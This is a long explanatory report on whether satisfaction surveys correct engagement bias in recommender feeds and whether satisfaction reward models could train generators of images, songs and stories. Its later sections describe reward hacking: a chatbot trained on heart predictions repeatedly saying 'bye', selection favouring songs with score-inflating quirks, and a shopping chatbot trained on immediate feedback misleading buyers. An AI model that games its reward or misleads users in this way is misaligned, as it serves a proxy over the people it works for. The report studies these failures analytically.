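To correct short-term engagement bias, a signal has to change the order of items where immediate behaviour and later judgement conflict. If people sit through a dull video for ten minutes but leave a useful tutorial after forty seconds, the tutorial has to move up. Users also have to end up better off on a measure that the platform didn't train on, because a system trained on answers to "Are you satisfied with this video?" should get more people to answer yes, just as a system trained on clicks gets more clicks.

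Here is an invented case that shows why the first condition matters. A platform replaces 100 videos in people's feeds. In 80 cases the new video simply suits the viewer better, so they watch for a minute longer and rate it one star higher. The other 20 cases are conflicts between a short, useful video and a long one that is hard to stop watching. People watch the short one for two minutes less but rate it one star higher. Feed A switches from the long videos to the short ones, and feed B does the reverse:

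| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| 80 better matches | +80 minutes, +80 stars | +80 minutes, +80 stars |
| 20 conflicts | −40 minutes, +20 stars | +40 minutes, −20 stars |
| Total | +40 minutes, +100 stars | +120 minutes, +60 stars |

Both companies could announce that ratings and watch time had risen together, but feed B has made short-term engagement bias worse.

### When ratings and watch time rise together

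Survey answers and engagement both improved in the live results from Kuaishou and Meta, which look like the bottom row of that table. This may be because the new systems match people to videos better.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, a 2026 paper with experimental evidence from Netflix, models how a poorly matched recommendation does harm. In the model, recommending a title adds a bonus to its appeal. Suppose a viewer would get 6 points from a documentary and 5 from a thriller, and the bonus is 2. If Netflix recommends the thriller, its appeal rises to 7, so the viewer picks it but still gets only 5 points. If Netflix recommends the documentary, the viewer picks it and gets 6. The better recommendation helps the viewer even though there was no conflict between what they wanted on impulse and what they would choose on reflection.

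Kuaishou's data fit this reading. Li and colleagues found that people engaged more than their own average with videos they called satisfying, so a model that finds more of those videos should also raise engagement. Meta says its survey model led to more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones, along with more likes, shares and follows. This is roughly what one would expect if people were shown more videos that match their interests, such as bread videos for keen bakers.

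The systems may instead have corrected some bias, with people staying longer because the feed had improved. A rise in watch time is consistent with this, since sessions in Kleinberg and colleagues' two-system model also get longer when the reflective self stays interested.

Google's test of its satisfaction reward comes closer to meeting both conditions. People dismissed fewer videos, although the system wasn't trained to reduce dismissals. The estimated shift from unsatisfying to satisfying engagement also suggests that the order of videos changed in at least some cases where engagement and satisfaction conflicted, but that estimate also came from a model trained on survey answers. TikTok's tests partly meet the second condition, because people reported and disliked fewer videos. The tests don't show whether TikTok demoted any videos that people would otherwise have watched to the end.

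Metrics labeled "satisfaction" sometimes measure engagement. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) describes a way to reduce bias in satisfaction labels. The method was tested for seven days on top of two existing ranking systems, one of them Kuaishou's EASQ, and every metric improved significantly in both tests. The paper's "user satisfaction metrics" were retention, time in the app, watch time, video views, likes, follows, forwards and comments. An extra hour in the app that a user regretted would have improved several of these metrics and worsened none.

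### Demotions that cost engagement at first

Better evidence comes from changes that reduced engagement in the short run, because a change that only improved matching shouldn't do that. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos lowered watch time before raising it. Facebook users with fewer quality terms in their ranking were more active at first but less active in the end. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the Facebook terms that mattered most were those against clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements.

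These experiments meet the first condition. People were watching and clicking on the demoted items, so ranking by short-term behaviour would have kept those items near the top. The harm from clickbait would also probably be delayed, since it takes a few disappointments before someone stops trusting a feed.

The YouTube and Facebook experiments are weaker on the second condition, because the long-run outcome in both was more activity, which isn't the same as users being glad of it. They also tested quality classifiers rather than satisfaction models, so they are evidence that the bias exists and that some correction can help, but not that surveys would provide that correction. The evidence is second-hand too. Cunningham and colleagues take YouTube's result from a book by Doerr that quotes a YouTube executive, and Facebook's two-year result from a book by Horwitz. They give no size for the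 eventual fall in activity at Facebook and no margin of error for either experiment.

In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by how it predicted users would answer the "worth your time" survey question, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The predictions were not trained to reduce misinformation, so the drop is more than a system improving its own score. It is harder to say whether readers were better off. They may have been, if false posts waste people's time, but a reader who believes a false post might call it very worthwhile. The result is about the quality of the posts, which in this case happened to improve when Facebook used the survey predictions.

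Another Facebook analysis, from 2022, separates the training signal from the outcome more clearly. The company trained a model to predict "lightweight" negative feedback, such as pressing the X in the corner of a post, and used it in ranking. Answers to three survey questions that the model had not learned to predict then improved: "worth your time" by 3.3%, "helps to understand political issues" by 3.9%, and "leads to useful political discussions" by 4.3%. The share of what Facebook called viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. However, by this report's definitions, a button press is closer to behaviour than to a survey, and the summary by Cunningham and colleagues doesn't give the effect on engagement or retention.

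In 2020, Facebook tested demoting posts that users would probably call "bad for the world." The New York Times reported that year that the demotion made objectionable content less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often. The company then tried a weaker demotion that left more of those posts in the feed and did not reduce the number of sessions.

The lost sessions don't prove that users were worse off, since someone who used to open the app to argue with strangers may be happier doing it less. But surveys and retention, the two corrections this report covers, gave conflicting results, and Facebook chose retention. The survey question was also about the world rather than the user's own experience, so there was little reason to expect that following the answers would bring people back.

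### What Twitter users said they wanted

Outside researchers can ask people about individual posts without a platform's cooperation. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, then mixed the two sets in random order. People said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

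People wanted the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations. If the answers followed a bell curve, people would prefer the engagement-ranked tweet in about 52% of random pairs. For political tweets, they wanted the engagement-ranked ones less, by 0.18 standard deviations. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed, so the algorithm's advantage was much clearer in people's behaviour than in their judgements.

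The political tweets that the algorithm chose also expressed more anger (by 0.75 standard deviations) and made readers angrier (by 0.37), so it seems unlikely that readers were secretly pleased with them. Angry people following angry accounts can't explain the difference, because the baseline contains only accounts people chose to follow.

The researchers then built a third feed by scoring each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and keeping the top ten of the roughly twenty tweets. Its tweets expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than those in the engagement feed, and more happiness, and readers' own feelings differed in the same way. The third feed was also less partisan and less hostile towards political opponents.

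The drop in partisanship is weaker support for stated preferences than it seems, because nearly all of it came from removing tweets by the other side. People asked to reflect on what they wanted to see apparently wanted fewer tweets from their opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

Some of the political favouritism in Twitter users' answers may be what they want after thinking about it, rather than another impulse. Earlier research by Agan and colleagues on Facebook, which Milli and colleagues discuss, found that ranking by stated preference *reduced* exposure to people's own racial or religious group. This may mean that Facebook users dropped that favouritism on reflection, while Twitter users kept the political kind. If so, the feed ranked by stated preference would have less short-term engagement bias but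 more political favouritism, which some people care about more. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets, instead of at random, greatly reduced hostility without adding more tweets from the reader's own side.

The experiment meets the first condition better than any company test described here, because it identifies the posts on which engagement and judgement differ. It meets the second only hypothetically, because nobody used the third feed. The researchers built it from answers people had already given, and the improvements in mood come from the same people's answers about the same tweets. They also had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm.

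A platform would also have to predict the survey answers. One company reported a correlation of about 0.2 for its satisfaction model. At that correlation, and under the usual assumption of a normal distribution, ranking by predictions would capture roughly a fifth of the improvement in stated preference that ranking by the real answers gives.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to label the values that posts expressed. Users' own values correlated positively with those in posts from accounts they followed (0.30 on average), but negatively with those the algorithm amplified (−0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans). A replication again found a negative correlation for Democrats but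 a very small positive one for Republicans.

Likes and reposts agreed with people's values, while replies were close to neutral for Republicans and slightly opposed for Democrats. This makes sense if people often reply to posts they object to. In code that Twitter released in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like.

If replies are causing the bias, a platform could reduce it by changing its weights, without surveys. Facebook did something similar in 2021, when it stopped promoting political posts on the basis of predicted comments and shares. But the evidence about replies is thin. The researchers recorded 961 engagement actions from 149 people, and about 7% were replies, which would be only about 65. The study is also observational, and people's values don't necessarily match what they want from a feed, since someone who cares deeply about nature may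 open X to follow football.

### Recommending what people would ideally read

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) first showed 898 people 52 posts of news articles and asked how much they *actually* wanted to read each article and how much they would *ideally* want to. They then trained two models, one to predict each kind of answer.

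In the main experiment, 6,488 new people reacted to 42 of the posts. The models used those reactions to choose one of the remaining ten articles for each person, based on either their actual or ideal preferences. A control group got a random article. The researchers compared the two kinds of recommendation among the 2,504 people for whom the models picked different articles. The model based on ideal preferences was more likely to pick personal finance tips, for example, while the one based on actual preferences was more likely to pick a salacious paternity scandal.

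Everyone then read their article, whether or not they had chosen it. Apart from the first row and the payment, the figures are averages on a seven-point scale:

| | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would pay per month | 1.84 | 2.19 |
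| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

This is the clearest published case of a correction that meets both conditions. The models gave different results for the article, and immediate behaviour favoured one model while later judgement favoured the other. The questions about being "better off" and "time well spent" also differed from the question used to train the model.

An enriching recommendation does nothing for people who ignore it, as Anwar and colleagues point out, and fewer people chose the ideal article. The figures allow a rough check on whether that cancels the gain. Let b be the rating that a person would give to whatever they do if they turn the article down. The average gain over that alternative is then:

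gain = share who choose the article × (rating of the article − b)

For "better off", the ideal recommendation gives 0.40 × (3.91 − b) and the actual one 0.52 × (3.20 − b). The ideal recommendation comes out ahead whenever b is above about 0.8, which covers the whole scale if its lowest point is 1. For "time well spent" it comes out ahead only if b is above about 2.6. If people would otherwise do something they consider a real waste of time, the more tempting article does more good, because more of them read it. (This treats the ratings as amounts one can multiply, which is a stretch.)

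The wording of the survey question also matters. The actual model scored half a point higher on enjoyment. A platform that trained its satisfaction model on "Did you enjoy this?" would have learned to recommend the paternity scandal, while one that asked about time well spent would have learned to recommend the finance tips, though both would have replaced clicks with satisfaction.

The experiment still covered only one article in one sitting. People answered straight after reading, and some may have said that finance tips made them better off because it seemed the respectable answer. The experiment doesn't show whether anyone saved money, or whether people would keep using a service that showed them finance tips every day. They said they would be slightly more likely to return, but nobody checked whether they did.

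### Field experiments since 2025

Newer experiments have people use altered feeds for longer. *Compass* (2026) describes a tool that prompts people to reflect on posts while they scroll and adjusts the feed to their answers. Content that people said they wanted more of made up 49% of the feed with the tool and 20% without it, and 59% of watch time with the tool and 21% without it. People with the tool also rated their time as better spent, but the difference was not statistically significant. The sample was probably small, since even the large difference in feed content had a p-value of only .009, so the study could easily have missed a real improvement in how people felt.

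The largest of these experiments was *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which used a browser extension to change the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 American election. Some people got the normal ranking. The others got one of five alternatives, which used language models, not people's own judgements, to find more constructive posts, posts that both parties would value, or news from credible sources.

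Political hostility fell slightly. Time spent fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X. The researchers conclude that one can't assume every platform has already found the best trade-off between business and social benefit. A ranking not designed to hold attention can increase time spent on X, so a rise in engagement after a survey model goes live is weak evidence of what the surveys did.

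People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline came mainly from the feeds that added news and those that challenged political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that these feeds may have displaced posts from accounts people followed. So a feed can move away from engagement without moving towards what its users value, and a platform that wants to give users what they value has to measure that directly.

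### Why overall satisfaction hardly moves

Experiments have mostly failed to find the gains in happiness, with the platform or with life, that one might expect if a correction makes people better off. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being. According to Cunningham and colleagues, even large ranking changes typically shift measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its reorganised feed and found no difference in general well-being between those who had it and a six-month holdout group. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced negative comparisons with other people by 2% but had no effect on well-being.

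Failing to detect an effect is different from showing that there isn't one. *Statistical power* is the chance that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, a simple comparison of two groups needs about:

people per group = 15.7 ÷ d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of people needed:

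| Effect (standard deviations) | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 390 |
| 0.05 | about 6,300 |
| 0.02 | about 39,000 |
| 0.01 | about 157,000 |

These are people who answer the survey. If 2% respond, the platform has to ask fifty times as many.

If Facebook's 100,000 people were split evenly, its survey had a good chance of detecting an effect of about 0.02 standard deviations, so the null result is decent evidence against anything much larger. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, 3,739 people answered the final survey, and a simple comparison would reliably detect only effects of about 0.1 standard deviations or more. They detected a change in polarization less than a third that size because they could compare people's answers with their own earlier ones, which removes much of the variation between people. This method works less well for anything that fluctuates from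 week to week, as well-being presumably does.

An average effect of 0.02 standard deviations could mean that nobody would notice the change. It could also mean that 2% of people improve by a full standard deviation and everyone else stays the same, which would be 20 million people on a platform with a billion users. Several platforms at the workshop said they often see large differences between countries, age groups, and frequent and infrequent users, though others disagreed.

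Small effects have ordinary explanations. A ranking change replaces some of the posts in a feed that takes up perhaps half an hour of someone's day, while their job and health affect the whole day. Experiments also miss effects that occur only when everyone gets the new feed, such as publishers changing what they produce. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues warn against treating the null results as proof that platforms don't affect well-being.

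Corrections are hard to test because the measures that change enough to detect, such as ratings of individual videos, tend to be the ones the system trained on, and the independent ones hardly change. A reasonable compromise is to train on one question and evaluate on a different one, asked later. A platform could train on whether people were satisfied just after a video, then ask a separate sample a few days later whether the videos they saw were worth their time. That still wouldn't measure well-being, but a system would find it much harder to score well just by learning which videos get a quick yes.

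### The public evidence on retention

Platforms would adopt satisfaction models more readily if the models also increased retention. Cunningham and colleagues (2024) write in their abstract that item-level surveys can increase retention further than engagement signals do, but they are more cautious in the paper itself. Several platforms told them that predictions from at least one of their surveys correlated with long-term retention, but that predictions from other surveys did not, and that the result depended on the survey's wording and the definition of retention. The researchers knew of no clear public evidence on the question.

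In later company papers, TikTok, Kuaishou, and Bakhshi and colleagues report gains of 0.01% to 0.04% in retention or sessions, and Meta reports a gain without giving its size. *USM* also reports that the share of people who say they like a video correlates strongly with TikTok's daily active users. But both could rise during school holidays, for example, without one causing the other.

These gains would matter to a business, since a 0.04% rise in daily users is 40,000 people on a platform with 100 million. But they are fragile evidence, partly because the tests are so short. Kuaishou's test lasted a week. If retention responds as slowly as the experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought, a week captures about 15% of the eventual effect, so a 0.04% gain could grow to nearly 0.3%. It could also reverse, as watch time did at YouTube.

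Companies also choose which tests to publish. Suppose a new model raises retention by 0.02%, the standard error is also 0.02%, and companies publish only statistically significant gains. The published gains would then average about 0.05%, two and a half times the true figure. This can happen without any cheating, because in this example a result reaches significance only when chance inflates the measured gain.

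Most of these tests also change several things at once. A new survey component adds parameters and inputs as well as survey answers, and any of them could improve a feed. A platform could check this by training the same component on shuffled answers, which would keep the added parameters and inputs but remove the information in the answers. If the real answers did no better than the shuffled ones, the survey information did not contribute to the improvement.

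A week is long enough to learn whether people dismiss or report fewer videos, but too short to support claims about what they value over time. A drop in dismissals and reports is fairly believable when the company didn't train on them. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) says that little or no published research covers how long a change to a recommender takes to work or how long the effect lasts.

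The recommender also keeps learning from what people do during a test. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment on a temporary campaign that a platform ran for social good. The campaign changed what people looked at, the algorithm learned from this, and the platform became more engaging even after the campaign had ended. Measuring only the campaign's immediate results would have missed this effect.

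Longer tests are possible. Jiang and colleagues tested Pinterest's revisit signal for two months, and a platform could test a satisfaction model for as long.

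## The argument for using satisfaction models to train generators, premise by premise

A feed chooses among works that already exist, while a generator makes a new image, song or story for each request. The company training the generator still has to decide what counts as a good one. In principle, the company could train a satisfaction model on survey answers about generated works and reward the generator for works the model scores highly.

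### How a reward model trains a generator

Ai, Dou and Zhang (2025), in *Improving GenIR Systems Based on User Feedback*, describe this kind of training as two steps: computing rewards for a model's outputs, then adjusting the model to earn more of them. The rewards often come from a reward model, which reads a request and a finished work and returns a score. Developers usually train it on people's choices between two outputs:

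P(people prefer A to B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ again converts any number to one between 0 and 1. A satisfaction model would do the same job but learn from survey answers, ideally ones people gave after living with the work for a while.

The simplest way to use the scores is *best-of-n*, in which the generator makes n works and the company keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the generator itself, so that high-scoring works become more probable. It usually includes a penalty for straying too far:

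objective = average score − β × KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how much the generator's outputs differ from those of the version it started as, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. In the ideal solution, each work's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(score ÷ β). Suppose a generator initially writes each of two songs half the time, and the songs score 0.8 and 0.4. After training, it would write the higher-scoring song 88% of the time with β = 0.2, and 98% of the time with β = 0.1. A lower β makes the generator respond more strongly to differences in score, including those caused by scoring mistakes.

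The argument for using a satisfaction model here has five premises:

1. People's instant choices among generated works depart from their later judgement, as they do in feeds.
2. People can report that later judgement.
3. A model can predict it for works nobody has rated.
4. The prediction stays valid while the company trains the generator against it.
5. If the company uses retention, it can credit a person's return to particular works.

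A company that relies only on surveys can do without the premise about retention, but it needs all the others.

### Do instant choices mislead?

Some of the clearest evidence that they can comes from shopping advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained one version of a chatbot on immediate feedback and another on feedback given after a simulated outcome, with a language model standing in for the human raters. They then recruited 200 people, who asked one of the two chatbots about products whose features they couldn't see. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and everyone rated the chatbot again:

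| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating with hindsight, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

In the shopping study, immediate ratings barely distinguished a chatbot that misled people from one that didn't. People changed their minds later because they learned a fact, such as that a television lacked the resolution they wanted. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, by contrast, people know what they want but act on impulse instead. A song has no hidden specification, so the shopping result applies to generated art only where people learn something about the work over time.

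People's first choice will often differ from what they would choose after more time. Someone comparing four small images will probably notice the bright colours before the mangled hand. Enjoyment of a song can also change with replays. Suppose song A gives a listener 9 points of enjoyment the first time and 0.15 less with each replay, while song B starts at 5 and gains 0.05. The songs are equally enjoyable on the twenty-first play. Over fifty plays, A gives about 266 points and B about 311, but a listener who had to choose after one hearing would keep A.

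The argument is much weaker for an image made for one slide. A presenter asks for a lighthouse, glances at four, picks one and shows it for twenty seconds. That instant choice is almost the only judgement that matters, and a satisfaction model could add little to the record of which image the presenter downloaded. People who use generators also tend to state what they want, as Ai and colleagues point out, whereas a feed has to infer it. Short-term engagement bias is therefore likely to be smaller for works with a clear purpose and brief use than for works people return to.

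### Can people report what they think later?

A company could wait a month and then ask about the song. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that people can give feedback indirectly and asynchronously, so training can continue in the meantime. The company would use the late answers in its next round of training.

The survey would also have to reach the right people. Suppose 20% of listeners keep playing a song and would rate it 9 out of 10, while the other 80% give up on it and would rate it 4. If the survey appears on the fiftieth play, the song scores 9, although the average rating across all listeners would be 5. A survey on a fixed date would include the people who gave up, though many of them may barely remember the song.

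Liang and colleagues avoid the wait by having a language model simulate what happens after the advice. This works for shopping because the simulation can leave out the chatbot's advice. Whether a television has a certain resolution doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so the chatbot gains nothing by making the product sound better than it is. But a simulator of how someone feels about a song on the fiftieth play would need the song as input. It would then be another reward model, with errors that training could exploit.

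Stories raise the problem of which part a rating is about. Here is an invented example with two openings:

| | Rating of the opening alone | Rating of the whole story |
|---|---|---|
| A locked-room murder that the ending never explains | 8 | 5 |
| A quiet breakfast that the ending shows to be full of lies | 6 | 9 |

An app that writes one chapter at a time and collects a rating after each would learn to write scenes like the murder. Asking for a rating only at the end fixes this, and the usual training set-up allows it because a reward model can score the complete text. But one rating for 5,000 words gives little indication of which passages affected it. *Feedback by Design* (2026) similarly criticizes chatbot training for relying mostly on coarse signals, such as a thumbs up or down on a whole response, and proposes letting users highlight and comment on particular passages. After finishing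 the story, a reader could mark the breakfast scene as the best part, though few will take the trouble.

It may also be unclear whose judgement to collect. Suppose someone asks for a comic song for a colleague's retirement party. They love the result because it includes every joke they requested, but the guests find it long and baffling. A survey in the app reaches only the person who asked, so a generator trained on the answers would learn to follow requests closely even when that makes the song worse for its audience. The requester's opinion is the right one to use for a private poem, but for an advertisement or a wedding song it is mostly a guess about what other people will think, so the company would need to survey the audience as well.

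So people can report a later judgement in many cases, but a proper survey has to include people who abandoned the work and people who never used the app, which is considerably harder than putting a question under a video.

### Can a model predict it for a work nobody has rated?

Meta has tried something similar with its chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would leave a heart on a response, which users do about 0.1% of the time. They used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. Each version's average score was compared with the change in heart reactions in live tests, and the correlation was 0.95.

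A heart is an engagement signal, not a survey answer, but the result suggests a model can learn to predict a very sparse human response from the text alone. The result doesn't mean the model can tell which of two responses a given person will like. Averaging over 10,000 responses removes most of the error. If the versions' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.15, and errors on individual responses are independent, a model with a correlation of only 0.2 for single responses would still reach about 0.95 for whole versions. Such a model would be very useful for deciding which version to release, but much less useful for choosing a song for a particular listener.

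The reward model was also poor at telling factual responses from false ones, presumably because users often can't either. A satisfaction model for stories could likewise miss anything readers don't notice when they answer.

A satisfaction model for a video feed can use the record of who else watched a video and what they did next. A newly generated work, such as a song, has no such record, so the model has to rely on the song, the request and whatever the company knows about the listener. The request is an advantage, since "a calm song for my daughter's bedtime" reveals more about what would satisfy someone than most viewing histories do.

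The model also needs enough answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that, in experiments with language models, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. At a 2% response rate, a company would have to ask 100,000 times to get that many answers. Large companies can manage this for a general model, but perhaps not for every style of music or every later date when they might ask.

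### What picking the best of 100 gains

This example assumes that the satisfaction model is as weak as the one at the platform that reported a correlation of 0.2 for its feed. It also assumes that predicted and true satisfaction are jointly normal, so both follow bell curves and expected satisfaction rises in a straight line with the prediction. A generator makes 100 works, and the company keeps the one with the highest prediction.

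The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, according to the formulas in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The gain in true satisfaction is therefore:

expected gain = correlation × expected maximum = 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 standard deviations

This would lift a typical work from the middle of the range to about the 69th percentile. The company would gain slightly more, about 0.56 standard deviations, by always identifying the better of two works. Still, making 100 songs can be cheap, and no user wants to listen to them all, so a weak model that spares users from doing so could be very useful.

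Generating more candidates increases the gain, but slowly. Another formula, from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, gives an expected maximum of about 4.9 for a million draws. Making ten thousand times as many works would therefore only raise the gain from 0.5 to about 0.97. The selected work will also rarely be the one people would have liked best.

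Under these assumptions, stronger selection never makes the result worse. Gao and colleagues derive the same conclusion for a reward equal to true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. In their experiments, though, true reward rose and then fell.

They couldn't afford enough human judgements to measure this directly, so a large reward model stood in for people. Its choices between outputs supplied the labels for smaller reward models, which they then used to select or train language models. For best-of-n, the true reward followed a simple curve:

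true reward = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. The reward peaks at d = a ÷ 2b and is back where it started at twice that distance. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25. The best of about 150 outputs would then have a true reward of 1.0, and the best of 60,000 only about 0.66, even though its predicted reward would be higher.

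Larger reward models and more data reduced the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar pattern of over-optimisation in systems trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

### How rare errors erase the gain

Over-optimisation can come from errors that are rare but very large. Return to the satisfaction model with a correlation of 0.2. Suppose one song in 1,000 opens with a burst of applause, which raises its predicted satisfaction by 10 standard deviations but lowers its true satisfaction by 1. In a random sample of songs, the correlation would fall only from 0.20 to 0.18, which a routine check could easily miss. The effect on the chosen song is much larger:

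| Songs to choose from | Average gain without the error | Average gain with the error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.50 | +0.36 |
| 1,000 | +0.65 | −0.36 |
| 10,000 | +0.77 | −0.70 |

With 100 songs, there is usually no applause among them. With 10,000 there almost always is, and the applause wins.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general result. Errors are *heavy-tailed* if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Raising the score a work must reach eventually makes the selected works no better on average than unselected ones if the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true satisfaction, and true satisfaction has a sufficiently lighter tail. Stricter selection keeps helping if the errors are independent and have light enough tails.

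*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that some heavy-tailed errors can reverse the gain, so that among the highest-scoring items, a higher score goes with a lower true value. Under the paper's rough rule for such errors, selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995 between score and true value. A correlation of 0.9 would justify discarding only about the bottom half.

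The KL penalty doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a generator leaves 999 works in every 1,000 unchanged and replaces the other with a bizarre one that scores 1,000 points. The average score rises by about a point, but the KL divergence from the original generator stays small.

Nobody knows whether the errors of a satisfaction model for songs or stories would look like this. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for text and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails, which is mildly reassuring. But they think the errors are probably not independent of quality, in which case their reassuring theorem doesn't apply.

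### Choosing a work and making one

Even a model with no freak errors can fail on works unlike those it was trained on. Suppose a song with c choruses is worth 10c − c² points to listeners, so that five choruses are ideal. The songs in the survey have one, two or three choruses and are worth 9, 16 and 21 points. A straight line fitted to these scores rises by 6 points per chorus, which is nearly right for those songs. But it predicts about 57 points for a song with nine choruses, when listeners would give it 9.

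A ranker can make this mistake only if somebody has uploaded a nine-chorus song, but a generator can write one for every user, and training will push it to do so because the predicted score keeps rising. The main difference between feeds and generators is that a ranker selects from works others have made, most of which resemble those in its survey data, while a generator can produce works unlike any that people have rated.

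Kleinberg and colleagues remark that no party host can bioengineer potato chips to make guests eat as many as possible, but that a platform comes close by choosing from a vast amount of content. A generator can make new content without having to choose from what already exists. It also removes a safeguard, because a search engine or a feed can screen existing items before it shows them, whereas nobody can inspect a song that doesn't exist yet. People who make videos for feeds also learn what ranks well and produce more of it, but they have to make each video, which gives the platform time to survey viewers.

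Training can amplify a small regularity in the data, as it did with Meta's chatbot. Messages containing the word "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, probably because people leave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. When Han and colleagues gave the heart predictions a large weight in training, hearts rose by 28%, but the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. The correlation of 0.95 came from versions that had not been trained to earn hearts, so it was good evidence about those versions but much weaker evidence about one trained to raise its predicted hearts.

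If the company surveys people about the nine-chorus songs and retrains the satisfaction model on their answers, the error disappears. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with new labels, raises the final true reward in proportion to log k. But frequent rounds are hard to combine with delayed surveys. If a company waits a month for each set of answers, it can complete about twelve rounds a year, and the generator may have changed before the answers arrive. Immediate ratings allow faster corrections but bring back the bias that the delayed survey was meant to remove.

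A company can also limit how hard it optimises. Choosing the best of ten or twenty works without changing the generator would still capture part of the gain, and would keep most works close to those in the survey. The premise that predictions stay valid is therefore plausible for mild selection and doubtful for prolonged training. Success in feeds supports this premise less than any other that a survey-based system needs.

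### Can a company tell which work brought someone back?

A company that used retention as its objective would not need the survey. For some generated works, it is easier than in a feed to tell which item brought a user back. If someone reopens an app to play a particular song, the company can see from its records what they came back for, as Pinterest can with a saved Pin. People also tend to request only a handful of works per visit, instead of scrolling past sixty videos, so there are fewer items to credit.

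For other works, a user's return is weak evidence of success, or even a sign of failure. A presenter who got a good lighthouse image has no reason to come back until the next talk, while one who got a bad image may try again that afternoon. A reader will return to find out how a story ends, so training on returns would favour cliffhangers over endings. The person who requested the retirement song may return because they enjoyed making it, even though the guests did not enjoy it.

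Han and colleagues found that new users who left more hearts were more likely to still be active in their second week, with the odds 8% higher for each extra heart per ten responses on the first day. They accounted for how many prompts people had sent, but people who already liked the chatbot may leave more hearts and stay longer. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model than hearts.

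Experiments can help only in part. If a generator makes each image for one person, the company can't compare people who received that image with people who didn't. It can randomly give half its users images with warmer colours and see whether they return more often, but this would measure the effect of the colours, not of any individual image. Like a video platform, the company would also need millions of users to detect a small effect on how often people return. Retention is therefore better suited to comparing two versions of a generator than to scoring individual works.

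### Satisfaction and artistic merit

Even if all these problems were solved, and a model could predict exactly how satisfied each person would be with any work after any length of time, it wouldn't measure originality. If a generator reproduces a little-known poem word for word, a reader who has never seen the original will be just as satisfied as if the poem were new. Originality depends on what other people have already written, which a reader's satisfaction need not reflect.

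Craft is also distinct from enjoyment. A listener may enjoy a crude song because it reminds them of a holiday, or dislike a beautifully constructed one because it is about grief. A proofreader might find errors in a story that its readers never noticed. Skilful writing is often more enjoyable, so scores for craft and enjoyment are surely correlated, but that doesn't justify treating one as the other. Experienced musicians or editors can assess craft, though they may disagree with the audience and with each other.

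Whether originality matters depends on what the work is for. A company that makes images for slides can reasonably ignore it as long as it avoids copies, but one that claims its generator writes better fiction needs evidence beyond reader satisfaction.

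## What has been found with generated images, music, stories and text

Developers already train generators on human judgements, but mostly on ones made within seconds. None of the image, music or story models described below learned from answers people gave after they had known a work for some time, so the evidence that such answers would help is indirect. The closest tests are of chatbots, where researchers have compared people's first impressions with their opinions after they had learned more or used the system for longer.

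### Images: choosing between two pictures

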